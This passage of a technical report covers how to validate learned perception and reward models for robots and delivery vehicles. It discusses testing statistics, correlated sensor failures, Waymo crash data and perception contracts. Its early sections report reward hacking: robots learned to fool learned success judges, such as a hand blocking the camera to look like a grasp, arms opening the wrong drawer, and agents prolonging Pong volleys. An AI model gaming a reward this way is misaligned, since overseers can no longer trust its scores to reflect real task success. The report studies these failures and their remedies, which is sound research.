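A policy that has stopped learning can still drift into unfamiliar states. Small steering errors add up until the vehicle is at an odd angle to the kerb, a position shown in few of the classifier's training images. A wrong label then leads to another bad action. Nothing in this process selects for wrong labels, so the useful remedy is to collect data from the states the policy reaches. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes several ways to do this. In one, tested in simulated and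 real driving, a person takes over when the car enters an unsafe state, and the corrections are used to train the policy. People could also label the same recordings to train the classifier.

Training an agent on the classifier's labels is worse, because the agent learns to reach states that get good labels, whether or not those labels are true. It can learn this by trial and error, without any intention to deceive.

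Like the policy, an outside adversary can search for inputs the classifier gets wrong, but the adversary can also alter what the camera records, as with the stickers on the stop sign. A policy stops searching once it stops learning, so engineers can measure the classifier's error rate on that policy's own runs and expect it to hold while the streets stay similar. They can't count on that rate against an adversary, who may keep searching after the vehicle is in service.

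### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an account of joint work with DeepMind, describes the best-known early case. People compared pairs of short video clips of an agent, a neural network learned a reward that explained their choices, and the agent trained on that reward. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video.

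The people judging the clips made the original mistake, so a network that copied their judgement perfectly would have made it too. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges gauge depth and reported, without giving figures, that this dealt with the problem.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested a related weakness in the accompanying paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by training some reward networks only on comparisons from the beginning of training. These networks did poorly because the agent's behaviour changed and they had captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless volleys. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this kind of exploitation.

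### Robots trained on learned success detectors

Researchers now often use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to judge a robot's progress from video. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks in four simulation suites and on a real arm, with such a model's estimates as the only reward. The robots reached at least 50% success on 7 tasks with rewards from GPT-5, on 5 with rewards from Gemini, and on 24 with rewards from a model the team built for this purpose.

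The general-purpose models failed mainly because the robots found behaviour that earned high scores without doing the task. In a manual review of 100 runs, seeing success that had not happened was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures and 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but 9% of SOLE-R1's. The models sometimes mistook a blocked view for an object being lifted, much as the human judges had in 2017. Because the 100 runs covered all the methods, each percentage probably rests on a few dozen cases. Stronger models also now exist.

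*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) compares two purpose-built reward models on a real robot arm that had to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table. Each model also decided when the task was done. The earlier model, RoboReward, often gave its top score for the wrong action, such as picking up a different object, which ended attempts too soon and rewarded the mistake. The paper's own model, also called Robometer, gave a more reliable signal. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

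This gap was hard to predict from a fixed test of 100 recorded runs, on which the two models' F1 scores for detecting failures were 0.74 and 0.81. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed and the arm already tended to pick up wrong objects before training. RoboReward may therefore have reinforced the arm's existing mistakes instead of leading it to new ones.

Robometer itself was exploitable on another task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a simulated arm to open the middle of three drawers while the top one was slightly open. The simulator provided the true outcome, which the reward model could not access. They also trained policies on the true outcome and on a corrected reward described below, then ran policies of each kind on a real arm, with 120 trials per row.

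| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True outcome | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Wrong-drawer failures are runs that opened the upper drawer and failed the task. Training on Robometer raised both the success rate and the number of wrong-drawer failures, so an engineer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. Training on RoboReward had the same effect in simulation. On the real arm, the gap between Robometer and the true outcome was 14 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction agrees with the simulation.

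### Why the accuracy figure looked good

Before training, Robometer gave a random success a higher score than a random failure 85% of the time. Most of those failures were runs in which the arm achieved very little, and these are easy to recognise. Wrong-drawer runs made up only about 17% of the failures. Against them, a success scored higher just 53.9% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two comparisons:

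0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

Luo and colleagues explain the growth in failures with a standard result about training that pays a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If p(c) is the starting share of outcome c, r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy's share of c is proportional to

p(c) · E[exp(r/β) | c]

Under light training, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of the runs it competes with. Here successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs 0.32, which puts the other failures at about 0.18. As a rough calculation, if every run gets its group's average score and β is 0.5, success rises from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while runs that achieved little become less common. Wrong-drawer failures grow even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher on average.

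In a second, harder test of the rule, the arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one beside it. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer scored stacks from one position higher, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase only if the wrong cube was in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% when the wrong cube was there, and fell from 18% to zero when the cubes were swapped.

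Wan and colleagues argue that how good a score must be depends on how it is used. Accuracy on average can be enough for ranking recordings that nobody made with the score in mind. A score used as a training reward, or as a gate that decides whether an action may go ahead, must have no exploitable region. A shield uses its labels as this kind of gate, so they must meet the stricter requirement.

### Remedies with measurements behind them

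Checking against the truth has the clearest support. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures stayed at about their starting level when training used the true outcome. Outside a simulator, this would take a lot of work, because someone would have to judge every attempt, and one training run used 5,040.

Checking the reward before training takes less work. Luo and colleagues ran the starting policy 120 to 512 times, labelled the outcomes, and flagged the reward if wrong-object runs scored above the runs they competed with. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. However, it finds only errors that someone has thought to define and that the starting policy already makes.

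The corrected reward in the table needs no outcome labels. After each simulated run, the program returned every object not named in the instruction to its original place, re-rendered the images and gave them to Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward. In the stacking task, this reduced wrong stacks from 20% to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. The method requires a simulator that can move individual objects, and other kinds of error would need different corrections.

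Limiting the optimisation helped least. Wrong-drawer failures grew with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint, so gentler training only delayed them.

Retraining the judge on failures also helps, though the evidence is less direct. When Schroeder and colleagues removed real failed attempts from their model's training data, robots exploited the model substantially more. When Liang and colleagues added failures to their model's training data, its correlation with the true ranking of unfamiliar runs rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Exploitation also depends on what the reward measures. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that noisy rewards for keywords gave vision-language models new shortcuts, while semantic grounding reduced exploitation.

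Wan and colleagues propose scoring each trained policy with a panel of judges that were not used in its training, but they give no results for this on robots. A panel helps only if its judges make different mistakes. On the drawer task, RoboReward and Robometer both gave wrong-drawer runs nearly the same average score as successes, which suggests that the judges on a panel may share mistakes.

### Can engineers validate sensing offline?

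Mobileye's 2017 safety model depends on whether a car's driving decisions affect its sensing errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a company must test driving decisions on the road again after every software change, because other road users react to the car. They write that sensing "can be independent" of the car's actions, so a company can test it on recordings collected from many human drivers. They concede that recordings of the car's own driving policy seem "more adequate", but say that collecting them after every change would be impractical. They consider the effect of any reasonable policy minor, and propose to handle it by adding altered copies of the recordings (data augmentation).

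A simple bound makes "minor" precise. If the share of time the car spends in any situation is at most c times the recorded drivers' share, its error rate is at most c times the rate on the recordings. The parcel vehicle had no such protection, because an agent that spends all its time in the worst 1% of states has a c of 100, which can raise a 1% error rate to 100%. No value of c is large enough to cover situations missing from the recordings.

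The assumption is therefore reasonable for a car that drives much as people do, on the same roads, with the same sensors, and whose driving policy did not learn from its own classifier's labels. Augmentation can cover modest differences, such as a camera view shifted slightly to one side, but it can't reveal a child who was behind a van in the original recording. The car's choices can also make sensing errors less harmful. For example, in Mobileye's design, the car slows down in fog if its sensors work poorly there.

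The assumption becomes much harder to defend at the error rate Mobileye wants, about one dangerous mistake per billion hours. Suppose the car spends one hour in a million in situations that human drivers never get into, and makes one dangerous sensing error per thousand hours in them. Those situations alone would use up the entire allowance, even though the car's driving would look ordinary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make nearly the same argument against simulators, which is that a simulator accurate for one driving policy can miss a rare, strange action by another policy that confuses human drivers. A rare, strange approach to a crossing could confuse a classifier in the same way.

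The makers of a delivery vehicle that learns from its own labels would need to test those labels on the vehicle's own runs rather than on recordings of human drivers. People would have to check the labels from those runs, and check again after each round of training.

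## How low an error rate can be shown to be

People would have to check more labels to show a lower error rate. A few thousand can be enough to rule out common errors, but the rates that vehicle makers aim for would require billions or trillions unless the makers can justify a shortcut.

### Three divided by the error rate

Suppose a perception module misses a pedestrian with probability p on each approach to an occupied crossing, and the approaches are independent. The chance of N approaches without a miss is (1 − p)ᴺ. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean run would be surprising for a module this bad, so testers can reject the rate p with 95% confidence. They need

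(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, and therefore N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 approaches without a miss. If the module misses one pedestrian during the test, the requirement rises to about 4,700 approaches, and with two misses it rises to about 6,300.

No amount of testing can show that a classifier's error rate p is zero, because after N trials without a failure, any rate up to about 3/N is still plausible. Testing can't practically show even that a year will probably be error-free. For a vehicle that needs ten labels a second, eight hours a day, that weaker goal requires an error rate of about 1 in 10 billion. Testers would need 30 billion correct labels in a row to show it, which would take 95 years of continuous running. The actual time would be longer, because neighbouring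 frames are not independent trials.

People also tend to misread the 95%, which is not the probability that a system that passed is good enough (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017, *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*). Suppose 100 designs are tested. Twenty meet the target, and half of those pass. The other 80 narrowly miss the target, and 5% of them pass by luck. Of the 14 designs that pass, four, or nearly 30%, are not good enough.

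Berk and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the error rate and updates it with the test results. This gives testers the probability they want, that the error rate is below a given limit, but it doesn't save much driving. With a standard prior meant to express ignorance, a test with no errors needs about 1.9/p trials instead of 3/p.

### A billion hours

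Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye set a target of one death per billion hours of driving. They put the human rate at one per million hours and argue that people will expect machines to be a thousand times better. They also took the number from aviation, where they say it is the probability that a wing falls off in mid-air.

By the testing bound, showing such a rate takes 3 billion hours without a death. That is 90 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, the average speed implied by Mobileye's own conversion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the rounder figure of 1/p, or a billion hours, and they prove a lemma about how little even that much driving would show. If a system has an accident with probability p per hour, and p is below 0.1, the chance of no accidents in 1/p hours is

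(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e⁻² ≈ 0.14

When the error probability p is small, the chance of seeing no errors in 1/p trials is about 0.37. Suppose the target is one accident per billion hours and a company's system has one per 100 million, ten times the target rate. After 100 million hours of test driving, there is a 37% chance that the company has seen no accidents. No analysis of its results could then distinguish the system from one that never crashes.

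Mobileye plans to test sensing on recordings, which avoids repeating all this driving after each software change. But if engineers fix the software after it fails on a recording, an error-free rerun on that recording is not an independent test.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test ...?*, converted this kind of target into camera frames. They began with German roads in 2019, which had 4 deaths per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million. Their most favourable case runs as follows:

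| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven per death | | 250 billion metres |
| One labelled frame every 10 metres | ÷ 10 | 25 billion frames |
| 95% confidence, with no failures | × 3 | 75 billion frames |
| Ten times safer than human drivers | × 10 | 750 billion frames |
| Half of the allowed risk set aside for perception | × 2 | 1.5 trillion frames |

The least favourable case comes to 23,000 trillion. Several of the factors are acknowledged guesses, but no reasonable choice of values makes the number small. The estimate includes frames that look harmless, because driver-assistance systems have been involved in fatal crashes in situations that people would not have considered dangerous.

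Labelling 1.5 trillion frames by hand, at five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's annual output. A strong model could now do much of that work for far less money, but its own mistakes would limit how low an error rate the test could show. If the model misses the same pedestrians as the classifier, the test won't count those misses as errors.

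### Two channels instead of one

The proposed shortcut is to use redundant perception channels. If a vehicle has two channels that each miss a pedestrian with probability p, and the misses are independent, both miss with probability p². Two channels that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand would together miss one in a million, and testers can check each channel with a few thousand trials. This assumes that the vehicle treats a crossing as occupied whenever either channel reports a pedestrian, so it also responds to the false alarms of both.

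In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), arguing for Intel, which owned Mobileye, proposes giving a vehicle one channel that can drive with cameras alone and another that can drive with radar and lidar. Vehicles usually combine all their sensors into one picture of the world, and a system designed to rely on that picture may fail if mud covers the camera, even though the radar still works. If each channel goes 10,000 hours between dangerous failures, the pair should go 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could test one channel in a few months.

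Mobileye built its development programme around this idea, with one fleet of test cars that had only cameras and another that had only radar and lidar. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) says this design needs tens of thousands of hours of validation data instead of millions. It quotes the company's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, who compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asks how likely they are to crash at the same moment. But phones usually crash for internal reasons, while two perception channels observe the same street in the same weather, so the same conditions can cause both to fail.

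Gottschalk and colleagues worked out how much testing independence would save. Their favourable case allows perception to cause one death per 5 billion kilometres, a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre. With two independent subsystems, each needs only

p < √(2 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

or about one failure per 71,000 kilometres. For 95% confidence in the pair, they test each subsystem at 97.5%, which replaces the 3 in the testing bound by ln 40, or 3.7. Each subsystem then needs

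3.7 / (1.4 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 261,000 kilometres

At 100 frames per kilometre, the two tests require 52 million frames in total, and labelling them at the same price would cost about €40 million. A third independent subsystem would reduce the total to 1.5 million frames.

These savings also depend on the length of a trial. Weast squares an hourly failure rate, which in effect counts two failures in the same hour as simultaneous. If failures last only a second, most pairs in the same hour don't overlap. Squaring the rate per second would give 360 billion hours between joint failures rather than 100 million. Berk and colleagues use trials of a twentieth of a second and calculate that three independent sensors with a majority vote could meet a target of one error per 10 million hours after only 40 hours of testing. With one-hour trials, the same method requires about 10,500 hours. Testers therefore need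 to know how long failures last as well as how often they occur.

Counting only dangerous failures also lowers the reported error rate. Weast argues that an error should not count if it would not change what a safe car does, such as missing an object 50 metres from the road. Mobileye defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash. That is a sensible measure of harm, but it is hard to apply when testing on recordings, because whether a missed pedestrian leads to a crash depends on what the car does next. It is also the wrong measure for the crossing rule, which the car breaks by entering an occupied crossing even if it hits nobody.

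### When both channels fail together

The case for redundancy depends on independence. The usual measure of dependence is the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. If each channel fails with probability p, both fail with probability

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p) ≈ p² + ρp

The second term soon dominates, because p is much larger than p². With p = 0.001, the numbers are:

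| Correlation | Pedestrians missed by both channels, per million | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91 times |
| 0.25 | 251 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 600 | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 1,000 | None |

Berk and colleagues note that when failures are rare, the correlation ρ is approximately the chance that the second channel fails given that the first has failed. With a correlation of 0.6, the second channel catches only about four in ten of the pedestrians the first one misses.

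Weather alone can correlate two channels' errors. Suppose 1% of approaches are in fog, where each channel independently misses 10% of pedestrians, and neither misses any in clear air. Each channel then misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians overall. Both miss 1% of pedestrians in fog, or 1 in 10,000 overall, which is a hundred times the 1 in a million (p²) expected if their errors were independent across all approaches. The correlation is about 0.1. Berk and colleagues list gusts of rain and poorly reflecting objects as other possible shared causes.

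Testing each kind of weather separately would reveal this problem, though engineers can only separate conditions they have thought of. Berk and colleagues plan such a test for a single sensor. They divide 19.2 million hours among sun, rain, snow and cloud according to how common each is, which puts 960,000 hours in snow.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use three subsystems and a majority vote, and assume that any two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A wrong majority needs at least two wrong subsystems, and there are three possible pairs, so if each subsystem misses a danger with probability p, the vote misses it with probability at most 3cp². The same limit applies to ghosts, for a total of 6cp². With p at 1 in 100,000 per hour and c close to 1, this meets the target of one dangerous mistake per billion hours. They conclude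 that about 100,000 hours of data are enough, though 95% confidence would take roughly three times as many.

The value of c is about 1 + ρ/p, where ρ is the correlation, so the target is met only if ρ is below roughly 0.000007. If ρ is 0.01, c is about 1,000 and the bound is 600 times the target.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption by reasoning about what causes errors, without measuring c. Radar copes with bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, and cameras are the reverse. They concede that fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but argue that the camera will miss objects while the lidar will report objects that aren't there, so their errors differ. This is plausible in many situations, but fog also stops some laser pulses from reaching an object, so the lidar and the camera can both miss the same pedestrian. Their better argument is that a subsystem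 that reports many hazards in fog makes the car drive slowly, and errors are less dangerous at low speed.

Redundant sensors can still help when their errors are slightly correlated. Berk and colleagues calculate that with a correlation of 0.00001, a three-sensor system makes 3 errors per trillion hours. That is 7 million times the rate for independent sensors, but still far lower than the rate for one sensor alone. With a correlation of 0.0001, testing would take up to 5,900 hours, compared with 19.2 million for sensors that always fail together. Redundancy could therefore make testing practical if somebody could show that the correlation is this low.

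The hard part is showing that the correlation is low enough, as Gottschalk and colleagues prove. It has to be about as small as p, but the uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. The number of trials needed is therefore at least 2.7 divided by the target error rate for the whole system, nearly as many as testing the whole system directly would take.

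In their two-subsystem example, testers trying to confirm independence would have to see the first subsystem fail about 212,000 times without the second ever failing at the same time. The first subsystem fails once in 71,000 kilometres, so this would take 15 billion kilometres, the same distance as the direct test. Redundancy may well make the vehicle safer, but separate tests of the subsystems cannot show how much safer without an assumption about joint failures.

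### How often neural networks make the same mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between small image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks on handwritten letters and on the tiny CIFAR-10 images. Some pairs shared training images, design or the method for setting starting weights, and others differed in all three.

Using different designs and starting weights barely changed the correlation between the classifiers' errors. With shared training images, the correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for CIFAR-10. Separate training images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Two teams that build classifiers for the same camera may therefore get much less protection than they expect, even if they never share code or data.

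The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most confident group, when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. Some of these shared errors may be labeling mistakes, which would make two correct networks both look wrong. In the least confident eighth, the correlation was still about 0.25 for networks trained on separate images.

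They then trained networks to avoid each other's errors. A strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. Greater independence is not useful if the networks achieve it by making more mistakes.

To imitate different sensors, the researchers gave five networks views of the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. The average correlation between the networks' errors was about 0.25, much lower than with identical images. At least one of the five networks was right 97% of the time, compared with almost 100% if their errors had been independent. When failures are rare, a correlation of 0.25 makes a pair only about four times as reliable as a single channel.

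It is unclear how far these results apply to vehicles. The networks were small and made errors on 8% to 34% of images in the tests with ordinary pictures, while a vehicle's channels need failure rates thousands of times lower. Gottschalk and colleagues say the findings do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically far more than two views of a digit. Real sensors could have much lower correlations, but the correlations would have to be several orders of magnitude lower to support the product rule at Mobileye's target. The experiments are a good reason not to assume this without measuring the actual sensors.

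### What Waymo's cars have shown

In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called attempts to guarantee safety by accumulating mileage "naive at best". Since then, a commercial service has driven enough miles to answer some of the statistical questions. Waymo compares 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, with human driving in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
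|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where the human rate predicts about 93.

The Waymo figures come from federally required crash reports and include crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense parts of a city have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

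The comparison has other limits. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes in 2026, and none of the cities gets much snow. It does not adjust for the time of day. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if it contributed to them, because police data leave out vehicles that had no contact.

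An independent study supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to judge which minor incidents a person would have reported, and they counted only 64 such crashes by driverless Waymo cars. The results varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers also say that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars, partly because companies don't have to disclose their mileage.

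The two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's whole system is involved in far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on those streets. The cars had driven enough miles to show this because injury crashes are common. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance, and Waymo had about 180. Gottschalk and colleagues had noted that counting injuries instead of deaths reduces the data needed by a factor of roughly one hundred. But this evidence became available only after the cars were in service, so nobody could have used it to decide whether to release them.

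Deaths are much rarer, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Even if those 271.3 million miles had involved no deaths, the testing bound would show only that the rate is below about 11 per billion miles, which is higher than the 2019 average of 6.4 on German roads. Showing that a system meets Mobileye's target would require about 330 times Waymo's total mileage, all without a death.

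Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many deaths, but the result depends on the simulator being accurate in rare situations.

The mileage also covers many versions of the software. Waymo combines their mileage to get enough data and relies on separate tests to approve each release. Strictly, the 82% describes the average of past versions, and the current one could be better or worse. A release that doubled the injury rate would cause about seven extra crashes in 10 million miles. Waymo could notice that fairly soon because its cars drive millions of miles a week. A release that doubled the death rate could go unnoticed for much longer.

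The crash record is very weak evidence of how accurate Waymo's classifiers are. A car that misses a pedestrian in one frame can still avoid hitting them because it detects them in the next, brakes for another reason, or is nowhere near them. Remote staff also help the cars interpret confusing scenes. The classifiers may therefore make many errors for each one that leads to an injury, and some injury crashes may have involved no perception error.

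The crash record also does not measure how often the cars break rules. If a car enters an occupied crossing and the pedestrian jumps back unhurt, the crash count does not change. To estimate how often that happens, someone would have to review a sample of uneventful crossings, including ones where the car's sensors detected nobody.

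## Guarantees that assume a limit on the perception error

No practical amount of testing can show that every label is right, so a useful guarantee has to assume less. Engineers can state a set of errors, prove that the agent stays safe under every error in the set, and then look for evidence that the perception module's errors stay inside it. The guarantee becomes:

*If every reading lies within the stated set, and if the model of the surroundings is right, then every run satisfies the rule.*

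Assuming a limit on the error works well for quantities such as distance. A vehicle that allows for an error of half a metre is safe whether its estimate is 10 centimetres out or 40. The label *ped* is either right or wrong, so a rule that uses it can only allow for errors in one direction, as the crossing rule does by tolerating false positives. Several of the methods therefore replace a rule about pedestrians with a rule about distances or empty space.

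### Perception contracts

A perception contract states which readings are acceptable in each situation. Sayan Mitra and colleagues developed the idea for vehicles and aircraft that steer by camera, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let h(x, e) be the reading that the perception module produces when the true state is x and the environment (the light, the weather and so on) is e. Engineers choose a region R of safe states and a range of environments. The contract M then assigns a set of readings M(x) to each state, and it has to meet two conditions:

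1. For every state in R and every environment in the range, h(x, e) lies in M(x).
2. If the controller acts on any reading in M(x), the next state is still in R.

The second condition is a matter for proof and involves no camera. The first is a matter for testing and involves no control theory.

Suppose the delivery vehicle must stay within half a metre of the centre of its lane. Let x be its true distance to the right of the centre, in metres, and y the distance that its camera reports. At each step the controller steers back by half of y, while wind and the slope of the road push the vehicle by some amount w of up to 5 centimetres. The next position is

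x − y/2 + w

This stays within half a metre as long as x − y/2 is between −0.45 and 0.45, so the most generous contract is

M(x) = [2x − 0.9, 2x + 0.9]

In the centre of the lane, the reading may be wrong by up to 0.9 metres either way. At the right-hand edge, where x is 0.5, any reading from 0.1 to 1.9 is acceptable. The camera may therefore overstate the distance by 1.4 metres but understate it by only 0.4, because understating it leaves the vehicle too close to the edge. Engineers can check whether the camera stays within these limits by parking the vehicle at measured positions in sun, rain and dusk.

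The contract makes the test easier to pass, since large errors are usually rarer than small ones. The test still takes as long, and its result holds only in similar conditions.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied the method to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. The state in the lane example is a single number, while the states of these two systems have six and twelve, and their perception has several stages that include trained models. The algorithm adjusts the contract using both recorded readings and the safety requirement. It lists the states and environments in which the proof holds, along with conditions that might break it, such as a low sun. This list may be the most useful result, because an operator can use it to decide when not to rely on the camera.

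It is less clear how far the method extends. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* reports that earlier work built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car does not leave its lane. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that software can also detect lanes without machine learning. Lanes and runways are large, fixed and painted to be seen. M(x) is harder to write down for a street, where x would have to include the position of every person.

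If a reading falls outside the contract, the proof stops applying at that step. In the lane example, a vehicle at the right-hand edge whose camera reports zero could end up 55 centimetres from the centre. A correct reading at the next step would bring it back, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the vehicle has left R. The vehicle may also not detect the error, because checking a reading against the contract requires the true state, which the vehicle doesn't know.

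*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore reverses the contract so that it maps a reading to the error it might contain. In the lane example, a reading of 1.0 means that the true distance is between 0.05 and 0.95, and the controller can allow for that whole range. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* also works backwards from a reading to the states that could have caused it, then uses a "risk heuristic" to deal with the uncertainty. This approach can also reveal some failures. A reading of 2.5 would require a true distance of at least 0.8, so either the reading violates the contract or the vehicle is already outside its lane, and in both cases the vehicle should slow down.

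### Barrier functions with room for error

Control engineers often prove safety with a barrier function. This is a number B(x) that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. The controller may choose any action that satisfies

rate of change of B ≥ −α · B

where α is a positive constant. The agent can approach the edge quickly when it is far away but has to slow down as it gets closer, and it never crosses.

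Suppose someone is in the crossing, and let B be the distance d from the vehicle to the line. If the vehicle can set its speed u directly, B falls at the rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ α · d. With α at 0.5 per second, the vehicle may drive at up to 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres from the line and up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, and it must be stopped at the line.

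All this assumes that the vehicle knows d. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, deal with the case in which it has only an estimate. If x̂ is the estimated state, the condition becomes

(rate of change of B at x̂) − (a + b · |u|) ≥ −α · B(x̂)

The extra term, a + b · |u|, allows for how much worse the true situation could be than the estimated one. Both a and b grow with the largest possible error, ε. The constant a covers the chance that the agent is closer to the edge than it appears, or drifting towards it faster. The term b · |u| covers the chance that the action will have a different effect from the one predicted, so it is larger for stronger actions. For instance, the effect of turning the steering wheel depends on the vehicle's speed and heading. If those are uncertain, the error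 in the predicted effect can be larger for a sharp turn than for a gentle one.

In the example, b is zero and a is α · ε, which gives

u ≤ α · (d̂ − ε)

If the estimate can be wrong by up to 2 metres, the vehicle may drive at 9 metres per second instead of 10 when the line appears to be 20 metres away. It stops when the line appears to be 2 metres away, so it is actually between 0 and 4 metres short of it.

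Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, which has to balance as well as move. They also used the condition in reverse, to calculate how much error a learned model may have and to guide where to collect its training data. A perception contract divides the work in the same way.

A correct error bound ε is no help if it is so large that the controller has no safe action. If the line appears to be 1 metre away and the error may be as large as 2 metres, the inequality holds only at a negative speed, so the vehicle would have to reverse and might hit the car behind.

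When the error exceeds ε, the damage in this example is proportionate. If the line is always 3 metres closer than it appears, the vehicle stops up to a metre past it. But no value of ε covers an object that is missing from the estimate, such as an undetected pedestrian. The controller applies the condition only when the crossing is occupied, so if the label is "clear", the vehicle drives through at full speed.

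### Driving past a parked van

No classifier can detect a child completely hidden behind a parked van, but a vehicle can record which space its sensors haven't covered. The usual approach is to keep a map of the places where somebody could be, which at the start is everywhere. At each step, the vehicle removes the space that its sensors show to be empty, then expands what remains by the distance a person could have run since the last step. Hidden space therefore counts as occupied until the sensors show it to be empty, and space that drops out of view is gradually added back to the map.

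For the crossing rule, the vehicle must be able to stop before the line if the last hidden corner of the crossing turns out to be occupied. Let s be the distance from the line at which that corner comes into view, t the delay before the brakes act, and b the braking rate. The speed v has to satisfy

v · t + v² / (2b) ≤ s

and so the highest safe speed is

v = −b·t + √(b²·t² + 2·b·s)

The sight distance s follows from the position of the van. Suppose the van is 2 metres wide and stands against the kerb, and the vehicle's camera is on its front bumper and passes 1.5 metres from the van's side. By similar triangles, s is 1.75 times the gap between the van and the crossing. With a delay of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the results are:

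| Gap between van and crossing | Sight distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1.75 metres | 8.5 km/h |
| 2 metres | 3.5 metres | 14 km/h |
| 5 metres | 8.75 metres | 26 km/h |
| 10 metres | 17.5 metres | 39 km/h |

A ban on parking within 5 metres of the crossing would therefore help this vehicle more than any improvement to its classifier. Passing a metre further out would also help, but less. With a gap of 1 metre, it would raise the limit from 8.5 to about 10 km/h.

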